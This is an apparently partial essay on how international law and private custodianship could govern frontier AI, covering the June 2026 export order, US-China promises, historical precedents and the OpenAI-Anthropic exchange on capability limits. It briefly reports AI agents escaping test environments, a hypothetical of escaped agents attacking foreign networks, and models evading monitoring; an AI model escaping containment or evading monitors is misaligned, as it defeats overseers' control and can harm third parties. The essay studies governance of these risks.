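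An AI version of nuclear safeguards might track large stocks of chips, or the copies of a model's weights, to catch a company or government diverting them to a secret project. It would be of little use against an accident in which AI agents escape from a declared laboratory, because every chip would still be in its place.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards at home, although they voluntarily let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian sites. An AI treaty with the same exemption for the leading AI powers would not require safeguards in the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are.

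### Why the space rule may suit AI badly

Article VI is the most attractive model for victims, but lawyers already doubt that it can cope with AI in space. *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities* (2025) finds the space treaties inadequate for advanced AI and prefers the ordinary principles of attribution and fault in general international law. *AI in Orbit*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, questions whether a state can meaningfully supervise an opaque AI system. If it cannot, a claimant will struggle to prove that the state was at fault, and could recover nothing for damage in space, where liability depends on fault.

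It can also be hard to say whose activity it was. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* asks whether the state of the software's developer could be responsible under Article VI when the software causes damage. That question would come up often on Earth, where an American company might train a model that a German firm adapts and runs on servers in Ireland for a customer in Brazil. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into these supply chains and that liability regimes based on territory are inadequate for it.

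The rule would also be hard to apply to AI because of the scale of its use. A state can license every rocket launch because launches are few and conspicuous, but it can't supervise every conversation that a billion people have with a chatbot. Once a company has published a model's weights, there may be nobody left for the state to supervise.

These objections are strong against a rule that covers all uses of AI, but much weaker in the Brno case, where one known company ran an experiment on its own computers. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a government could authorise and supervise their most dangerous tests. Taylor Wessing's worry about opacity would remain, but a supervisor can check whether the test network is connected to the internet without understanding every step of a model's reasoning. A narrow Article VI for frontier training and testing is therefore easier to defend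 than a general one.

### A licence, an order and a block of shares

Suppose the US government had licensed the model before the test. The test would still not be an act of the United States under the Commission's articles. A licence gives the company permission, but the company is no more working for the government than a licensed driver is. The licence would matter for due diligence, because officials would have examined the model. If they insisted on proper containment and checked it, the licence is good evidence that they took care. If they read a warning that the agents could escape and approved the model anyway, the warning gives the Czech government the evidence it needs to show that they did not. Under an Article VI rule, the licence would meet the duty to authorise but not the duty to supervise, and the United States would still be responsible for the damage.

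An order to release the model would change more, depending on its terms. Article 8 covers conduct that the state instructed, so a private hacking test would become the state's act if officials ordered the company to run it against live foreign networks, but not if they only ordered it to sell the model to the public. The release order is itself an act of the state, because an official gave it. If officials forced the model out before its safeguards were ready and a criminal then used it on the hospital, the Czech government could complain about the order directly, without having to attribute the criminal's conduct to the US government.

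Of a government's ties to a company, owning shares changes the legal position least. International law treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when the shareholder is a government. If the United States owned a tenth of the company, or all of it, the Brno test would still be a private act unless the company was exercising governmental authority or the government had used its control to bring the test about. The same rule applies to the state-backed investor that holds 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. However, a director appointed by the government may hear about a dangerous test in advance, and the government will then find it harder to say that it did not know.

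Whoever owns the AI, a state's responsibility therefore depends on whether it directed the conduct, delegated public authority for it or adopted it afterwards. Otherwise, it depends on what the state knew and could have done, unless the state has accepted a stricter duty by treaty. Because of its order of June 2026, the United States can no longer plausibly tell another government that it has no means of stopping a private American model.

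## Whether other states would accept stewardship without ownership

International law requires fairly little of a government whose companies build frontier AI, but the government can promise other countries more. It could offer to look after the technology on everyone's behalf, as the nuclear powers say they do with their weapons, and expect a special position in return. Other countries would then have to decide whether to accept a government's promises about technology that private companies own.

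There is a short argument that they should refuse:

1. A steward makes promises to others about a technology.
2. A promise counts only if the one who makes it can keep it.
3. A state that neither owns nor holds frontier AI cannot keep promises about it.
4. So a state's claim to be the steward of privately held AI fails.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a government can be a steward of private AI has to reject at least one premise.

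### Making promises and being able to keep them

A state can call itself a steward without promising anything specific. In May 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China and the United States, "as two leading AI powers", needed to make sure AI served the common welfare of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That commitment is too vague for anyone to show that China has broken it.

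China's nuclear policy is much more specific. Since its first test in 1964, China has said that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shadows* (Tian 2026) calls this pledge a restraint whether or not it is legally binding. Other governments would at least know if China broke it. They need a commitment this definite before they can accept a steward, so promises are the right place for the argument to start.

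Other states can also reasonably require that a government be able to keep its promise, as long as the standard isn't too strict. No government can guarantee that none of its banks will launder money, but other governments still value a promise to inspect the banks and prosecute offenders, because it concerns the government's own effort. Nuclear powers would also fail a standard that required guaranteed results, since none of them can rule out an accident.

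### Airlines, banks and the differences from AI

States routinely keep promises about technology they don't own, so the premise that they can't is the argument's weakest. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, recounts how British and American campaigners tried and failed between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international organisations, though more modest international oversight survived. For civil aviation, that oversight came through the Chicago Convention of 1944. Each country certifies that the aircraft on its register are safe, and other countries accept the certificates if they meet agreed minimum standards. When a Delta jet lands in Tokyo, Japan is relying on the US government to have certified it properly, though that government owns neither the jet nor the airline.

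Banking works in a similar way. In 1988 the central banks of the leading industrial countries agreed that their large international banks, most of which were private, would hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk.

Both industries also show what happens when a regulator relies too heavily on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019, governments that had trusted American certificates for decades stopped trusting this one. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe followed a day before the American regulator did. In banking, later rules let the biggest banks measure risk with their own models, and many of those models proved far too optimistic in 2008.

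The US government depends even more on AI companies. It learned of the flaw in Claude Fable 5 from Amazon. *Silicon Sovereigns* suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between the public and private sectors, because companies now lead even in research. A government can promise other states that it will shut down dangerous AI systems without owning them, but it needs inspectors who can recognise the danger.

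A second difference is that AI models, unlike airliners, can be downloaded once their weights are published. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that some open-weight models are approaching the best closed ones on hacking tests, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation. A US promise to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals would therefore last only until somebody published a model with that ability.

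Even if the US government owned Anthropic and OpenAI, Z.ai could still publish its next model in China, so private ownership isn't the main cause of this problem. Government ownership would help only with American models that haven't been published yet, and a law could help with those too.

Private ownership does create a problem, because two parties can make promises about the same model. In early June 2026 Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, and the US took it away days later through its export order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI concludes that the struggle between Washington and the companies makes it nearly impossible to expect consistency in what companies promise other countries. Microsoft had tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court if any government ordered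 it to suspend its services there. That promise has some value, but Microsoft could lose the case.

### How much control each promise needs

Some promises require far more control over AI companies than others, but the argument doesn't account for this difference. The table starts with the promise that requires the least.

| Promise | What the government must control | What private ownership changes |
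|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in command of its own weapons | Its armed forces | Very little |
| Disclose dangers and accidents | Companies' reporting, with enough expertise to notice omissions | The company knows first and may leave things out |
| Withhold a model from certain users | Access to the model and the security of its weights | The company has to do the withholding |
| Pause training | What runs inside data centres | The government must find out about work that customers never see |
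| Share the benefits | A working model, computers and staff | The government must buy the service or force a company to provide it |
| Keep all AI under human control | How every developer builds, tests and runs its models | More developers to supervise, though no owner can guarantee the result |

A private supplier could make the promise about weapons more believable. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons gave foreign governments some assurance from the company as well as from the Pentagon. But according to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. The US government can still keep humans in command, but other countries have only its own assurance that it will.

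A government can promise disclosure to other states without controlling how anyone uses a model, but it needs companies to comply. Suppose the United States had promised that Britain's AI Security Institute could test every American frontier model before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access beforehand, although similar American organisations got it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company's decision would have broken the government's promise. The government could avoid this without owning the models by passing a law that requires companies to submit them to agreed foreign testers.

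Sharing benefits is harder. The US government might promise Kenyan hospitals cheap access to the best American models, but it would then need a company to serve the hospitals for years at a price they could afford. It could pay the company with public money, as governments do when they send private manufacturers' vaccines abroad. The argument from ownership is strong if the company is short of computing power or does not want the work, because the government would then need much stronger powers than it used in June.

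### A promise to halt training

Suppose the United States promises that no American company will train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A recent AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so one chip would take about 32,000 years to reach that limit. To reach it in 100 days, a company would need about 116,000 chips, which would cost several billion dollars and use as much electricity as a small city.

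The government would need a law before it could limit the size of a model, because its export powers do not directly cover a training run by American staff in Texas. Those powers might still slow a company down. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that keeping it in force would have been like telling the company to stop developing models. But barring foreign employees is a clumsy way to limit model size, and a company with enough American engineers could carry on.

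Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An executive order might be quicker, but China would have little reason to rely on one, since the next president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI reporting.

Large data centres would be easy to detect, because a handful of companies supply nearly all the chips and the sites use as much electricity as a city. Determining what the chips are doing would be harder, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A developer might also split the work between Texas and Norway, or train a model in four stages and describe each as a separate run. Inspectors would need records of what ran on which machines, and enough skill to tell whether the records were complete.

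The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a company could use an eighth of the computing allowed and still produce the kind of model that the promise was supposed to prevent. Officials would have to revise the limit regularly, and most of the people who know how fast methods are improving work for the companies.

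A halt to training is harder to confirm than the withdrawal of Fable in June, which any customer could see. People outside a data centre can't tell whether a training run has stopped. The government would probably need inspectors on site, protection for whistleblowers and penalties large enough to outweigh the value of a secret lead. At least one company might welcome a halt if its rivals had to stop too. Chatham House reports that Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause in June, but that the Trump administration found the idea unacceptable.

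If the government owned the AI companies, it could read their records and order staff to stop training, but that might not reassure China. The Soviet Union owned all its laboratories when it joined the ban on biological weapons in 1975, and it secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in them. A private AI company has foreign employees, investors who want news of the next model and competitors who would report it for cheating. So although private ownership makes a promise to halt training harder to enforce, it may also make violations harder to hide.

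### How allies reacted to the June order

Other governments saw American control over private AI in practice on 12 June 2026, when the export order cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British government asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials indicated any relief would probably apply worldwide. The European Union opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch off the model rather than the company that made it.

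French politicians were harsher. According to an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Grenada Chronicle, President Emmanuel Macron told the G7 summit that the order was a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. He also called the limits a bad thing and the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A paper from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, found that the American government's approach now closely resembled China's, in which the state asserts control.

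Macron also looked for a way around the ban, exploring with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the summit whether "trusted partners" abroad could receive the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). RUSI judged that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European and other allied officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. They had found that Washington could restrain Anthropic very easily and had promised them nothing about when it would. If the argument from ownership were right, we would expect them to have doubted Washington's ability to control privately held AI.

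In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said that strategic partners should be included in the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Including them might make such control acceptable. The United States could meet much of Sharaf's demand without owning any models, by promising to consult allies and give them notice before a cutoff. Keeping those promises would depend only on its own behaviour.

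Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June order with the Snowden leaks of 2013. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when the leaks revealed American surveillance of international email. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry thinks the order likewise treated allies as adversaries and will lead them to treat the United States the same way. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. Many of these projects predate the order, so the count doesn't measure its effect, but the order gave their supporters a very good example to cite.

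However, the allies did not break with the United States. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure chips and minerals. The commentary in AI Frontiers argued that Europe lost little in the short run, because other models could do most of the same work. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, even thought Europe was better off without models with such weak safeguards.

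The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than two months after Washington lifted the controls. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### What Trump and Xi did and did not write down

China and the United States have made some promises to each other about AI. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China published a list of eight understandings (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). One sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced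 the dialogue, calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said it would meet by November.

Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He preferred the voluntary accord that the leaders of six American technology companies had just signed.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), says that the two sides agreed to draw up a plan of action for stable relations. On AI, it reports only that Xi said both countries should prevent risks and always keep AI under human control; it does not say that Trump agreed. Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global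 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not discuss what the word meant.

The most specific promise came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement as covering "major" military actions, which could be a much narrower commitment. If an AI system picks out a single truck and a drone destroys it, that is a military decision, but few officers would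 call it a major action.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government included this agreement in its written statements after the talks, and neither has explained how it will work. By contrast, after President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

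Private ownership doesn't explain why the promise about military AI is so thin. Both presidents command their armed forces, and neither needs a company's permission to keep a person involved. The incident channel does depend heavily on companies. If agents escape from an American laboratory and break into a Chinese bank, the US government can warn Beijing only after the company has noticed and told Washington. Xi's wish that AI should always stay under human control is the broadest of all. To fulfil it, China would have to supervise its own private developers, several of which publish their weights, and even those developers could not guarantee what their models will do.

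### Duty and national advantage

Sceptics say, more simply, that governments talk about responsibility when it suits them. The June episode is good evidence for this, since Washington let American organisations have Mythos 5 back before any foreign ones. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had less to do with foreigners using AI than with Anthropic, which Trump had called a "Radical Left AI company". After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

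China's language also serves its own interests. Tian argues that greater capability brings greater responsibility, so the United States and Russia must take the lead in nuclear disarmament. That position is respectable, but it places the first duty on China's rivals while China's own arsenal is growing. A Chinese call for cooperation on AI safety may likewise be sincere and still benefit China, which is some months behind in AI and would like the leader to slow down.

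The sceptics are probably right about motives, but a promise can constrain a government that made it for selfish reasons. Tian warns that countries will weaken the authority of norms if they invoke them selectively. The nuclear powers still have to answer complaints about their promise to negotiate disarmament. Those complaints have not abolished the weapons, so complaints about AI may also have limited effect.

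Still, other countries have a stronger complaint when a government breaks a promise than when it refuses a favour. In June the British government could only ask Washington for an exemption. If the United States had promised its allies two weeks' notice before cutting off a model, they could have accused it of breaking its word, and other governments would have had reason to trust its next promise less. The United States could have made and kept that promise without owning any shares in Anthropic.

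## How an AI company could gain recognised standing as a custodian

Nobody appointed AI companies to look after frontier models on anyone else's behalf. Private bodies have held such roles before, with governments' agreement. For each, one can ask who gave it the role, what it had to do in return and who could take the role away.

### Two routes to private authority

According to *Unbundling the Regime Complex* (2016), private authority exists where a non-state body sets rules or standards that others adopt. In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green studied a century of environmental rules and found two ways private bodies gain this authority. States can hand a task to a private body, which is delegated authority, or a private body can write rules that no government asked for and persuade others to follow them, which is entrepreneurial authority.

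Climate policy has examples of both. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. Governments relied on private auditing firms to check that the cuts were real. A UN board accredited the firms and could suspend them, as it did with two of the largest in 2008 and 2009. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an example of the other route, is a method for companies to count their own emissions, written by a research institute and a business association. So many companies adopted it that California wrote it into a law in 2023.

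That law shows that private rules can become public ones. Green (2016), in *Blurred Lines*, examined when and why governments use private carbon-offset rules in their own regulations, and found many instances of this.

Green found that delegation had played a small but steady part in environmental treaties for fifty years, mostly in carrying them out. Most of the entrepreneurial rules, which private bodies wrote on their own initiative, were under twenty years old. The route depends largely on whether states agree on a task and have an institution to supervise it. If they do, they can delegate the task, but if they disagree and have no such institution, private bodies have more room to write the rules themselves. AI fits the second case, since the United States opposes global rules and no international agency supervises frontier models. AI companies would therefore probably start by making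 their own rules and trying to get others to follow them.

*A Theory of Private Authority*, a chapter of Green's book, argues that people accept such rules largely because they trust the expertise behind them. AI companies know a lot about building models, but it is less clear that this makes them experts in deciding who should have those models.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600. The charter delegated all English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope to a group of London merchants for fifteen years, and the Crown could end this monopoly on two years' notice if the trade did not benefit the country.

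The role then grew far beyond trade. Charles II let the Company make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1765, the Mughal emperor, whom the Company's army had helped to defeat, granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) points out that European and Asian states both treated such companies as sovereign. The people of Bengal had no say in either grant. Well over a million of them died in the famine of 1769 and 1770, while the Company went on collecting taxes.

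Parliament got its chance to impose conditions on the East India Company when the Company ran out of money and needed a loan of £1.4 million. The Regulating Act of 1773 made the Company share its political correspondence with ministers, and an act of 1784 created a government board that could direct its political and military decisions. In 1813 the Company lost its monopoly on trade with India. In 1833 Parliament made it give up trading altogether but let it keep governing India, now in trust for the Crown. The Crown took over in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857.

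The British state could always end the arrangement, but it didn't take over the Company until 85 years after first seriously regulating it. The Company paid money into the Treasury, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Atal and colleagues quote Thomas Hobbes, who had warned a century earlier that corporations could become lesser states inside the greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man".

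### The Red Cross committee

Five citizens of Geneva founded the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1863, without a mandate from any state, because armies were leaving their wounded to die on the battlefield. The next year the Swiss government called a conference, where twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention. The treaty protected the wounded and the people who cared for them, but gave the committee no role.

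For decades the International Committee of the Red Cross traced missing soldiers and visited prison camps because governments found this useful. States wrote some of that work into a treaty in 1929 and much more into the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Third Convention requires governments to respect the committee's "special position" and allows its delegates to talk to prisoners of war without witnesses. Of the three precedents, this status is the closest to the special responsibilities that states recognise in great powers, even though the committee is a private association under Swiss law whose members choose their own successors.

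The committee must be neutral and impartial, and it normally reports what it finds in a prison only to the government that runs it. States could end the committee's role by jointly rewriting the conventions. A single government can still refuse it entry, although doing so in a war between states would break the convention.

The committee has standing without an electorate, which could give an AI company some encouragement. But the committee waited 66 years for a treaty to mention it, and it doesn't sell anything or hold anything dangerous. It asks for access to prisons, while an AI company wants to keep something that other people fear or would like to have.

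### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the directory that turns a name such as wikipedia.org into the numerical address of a computer. In 1998 the US Commerce Department decided to hand this work to a private nonprofit, and ICANN, a new Californian corporation, took it on. Commerce used short-term contracts and approved every change to the list at the top of the directory.

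The US Commerce Department also showed that it could refuse ICANN. In March 2012 it cancelled the bidding for the next contract because no proposal met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract only at the second attempt. Two years later the US government offered to give up its role, provided that no other government or intergovernmental body took its place. The engineers, companies, governments and users who take part in ICANN spent two years designing a replacement for US oversight. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and the participants can now dismiss ICANN's directors and reject its budget.

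ICANN thus started on the first of Green's routes and ended near the second, since its authority now rests on acceptance by the directory's users. It still has to obey Californian law. In 2020 it blocked the sale of the registry for .org addresses to a group of investors after the state's attorney general objected.

I think ICANN is the most useful model of the three for AI, because the government supervised it for eighteen years and stopped only once somebody else could dismiss the board. The fit is far from perfect, since ICANN has one narrow job and no competitors, while AI companies compete to build something that nobody fully understands. The government could also have replaced ICANN fairly easily by handing the list to somebody else, but it would be much harder to find another team that could run Anthropic's models.

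### Bremmer's claim that companies act like states

Some writers think technology companies need anyone's permission less. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that a handful of them had begun to behave like sovereigns and compete with states for geopolitical influence. After the attack on the US Capitol that January, Congress and the courts did little at first, while Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used. The year before, Microsoft discovered a Russian break-in at US government agencies before the National Security Agency did.

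Bremmer thinks this goes beyond what the East India Company had, because the Company worked in physical space and through governments that stayed at least nominally in charge, while today's companies created the digital world and write its rules.

But Bremmer concedes that the servers, money and staff are all in places that states control. Lucía Bosoer, in *Between retreat and return*, agrees that the companies have become very powerful. Three of them had 65 per cent of the world's cloud computing market in 2024, and Denmark sent an ambassador to the technology industry as early as 2017. But Bosoer sees no clear sign of the state retreating, and notes that the companies' power has prompted governments around the world to demand more control over their own digital systems.

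The June export order supports the sceptics, since Anthropic had to obey it and could not respond in kind. Bremmer's picture is more accurate for countries such as Denmark or Kenya, whose governments can regulate an American AI company but have no control over its weights or staff. Even there, the picture only describes power. A Danish ambassador may visit a company because it is important, even if Denmark doesn't think the company should be in charge of anything.

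### Duties in state law

American states have started to treat the largest AI developers as a separate class. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. New York has already opened its register of large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

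These laws apply to companies based on size rather than conduct, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states by a date. But the treaty gave its five nuclear-weapon states a privilege, whereas being on New York's register brings a company only paperwork and the risk of a fine.

California did give the companies one unusual kind of influence. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them, and other developers followed. SB 53 made the practice mandatory but still lets each company write its own framework, which California can enforce with fines of up to $1 million. This fits Green's pattern of private rules moving into public regulation. It also encourages vague promises, because it is easier to fine a company for breaking a precise commitment than for failing to take "appropriate care".

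### Promises and the reasons behind them

A claim to custody needs a reason, and OpenAI gave two in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world. It also thought that stopping its development would be risky and very hard, because the benefits are so large and the cost of building it falls every year. Anthropic has long given a version of the second reason, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front.

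That may be true, but it is an argument for having somebody careful at the front, and any company there can make the same argument about itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told the New Yorker that Elon Musk badly wanted the world to be saved, but only if Musk could be the one to save it. Atal and colleagues use the remark to illustrate how technology founders in general see themselves.

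The companies have also invited outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of its research done by AI. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

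METR has real access at Anthropic, more than most industries give outside assessors before a law requires it. The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though, because Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't remove an examiner who works for the government. The arrangement will be stronger evidence of good custody once an assessor has published seriously damaging findings and kept its access.

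### The exchange on limits to capability

The clearest recent attempt by AI companies to make rules for each other began in late November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development and a shared way to measure it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

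The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as somebody guessing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A perplexity of 5, for example, is a loss of about 1.6. Under a shared limit, companies might promise not to train any model with a loss below 1.6 until they could reliably monitor what such models do.

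On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which labs rarely release. But *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets out three serious drawbacks he saw in using loss as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

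A company could also easily cheat the measure by changing its training so that the number gets worse while the model stays just as capable. If only pretraining counted, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more likely source of models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

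Kaplan's objections look right to me, and the first is close to decisive against using loss alone. The exchange still matters for standing, because two rivals published figures they would normally keep secret and argued in public about how to restrain themselves. Entrepreneurial authority usually begins this way, but here it has not got far. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the OpenAI executives did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI could point to one sacrifice of its own, a pause in training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment.

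Even a voluntary limit may need a government's help. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers for legal certainty about working with rivals on safety. Many of the companies' staff seem to think the labs can't manage this alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

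### What nobody has granted

The companies have plenty of duties and promises, but hardly any rights that come from somebody else.

| What a company has | What kind of thing it is | Who can end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | A promise, and a duty in California | The company can rewrite it but has to keep one |
| Incident reports and audits | Duties | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them |
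| Assessors inside the company | A promise | The company |
| Shared limits on capability | An offer to rivals | The companies, which have not yet agreed on a limit |
| The decision to release a model | A freedom that no law has taken away | Congress, or the Commerce Department through export controls |

The last row matters most, because a company may release a model only under the general freedom to do business that anyone has. The East India Company had a charter, ICANN had a contract and the International Committee of the Red Cross has the Geneva Conventions, but no AI company has a document that makes it a custodian. The closest equivalent is the voluntary framework in the executive order of June 2026, which gives developers a say in who gets a model first.

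The leading companies say they do not want the last word. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) holds that democratic processes, not labs alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, stating that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards.

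In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, test the most capable models before public release. The center could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI would therefore still decide whether to release each of its models, under rules made by governments.

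Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes more, calling for the government to have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic's later draft bill makes it less clear how much government authority the company would accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

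Judging by the precedents, a company that wants recognition should prefer Anthropic's June position. Each of the three bodies faced someone who could refuse it something important, and ICANN, which was refused in 2012, emerged with a new contract and probably a better reputation. The equivalent for an AI company would be a licence for a few years to hold and run models above a certain level. The licence would need security conditions, assessors the company could not dismiss, and a named authority that could revoke it. The authority would also need a plan for who would run the models after a revocation, or it could be as reluctant to act as Parliament was with the East India Company.

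### Objections to company custody, and some replies

The simplest objection to giving an AI company this standing is that nobody elected its leaders. That doesn't rule it out by itself, since most of the world accepts the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is also unelected. But the committee has very little power over anyone. The more a company's decisions affect people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, the less its expertise can make up for their having no say. Nick Bostrom's model of an investor-owned AI company, with shares open to buyers around the world, would give somewhat more people a say, but only those with money to invest.

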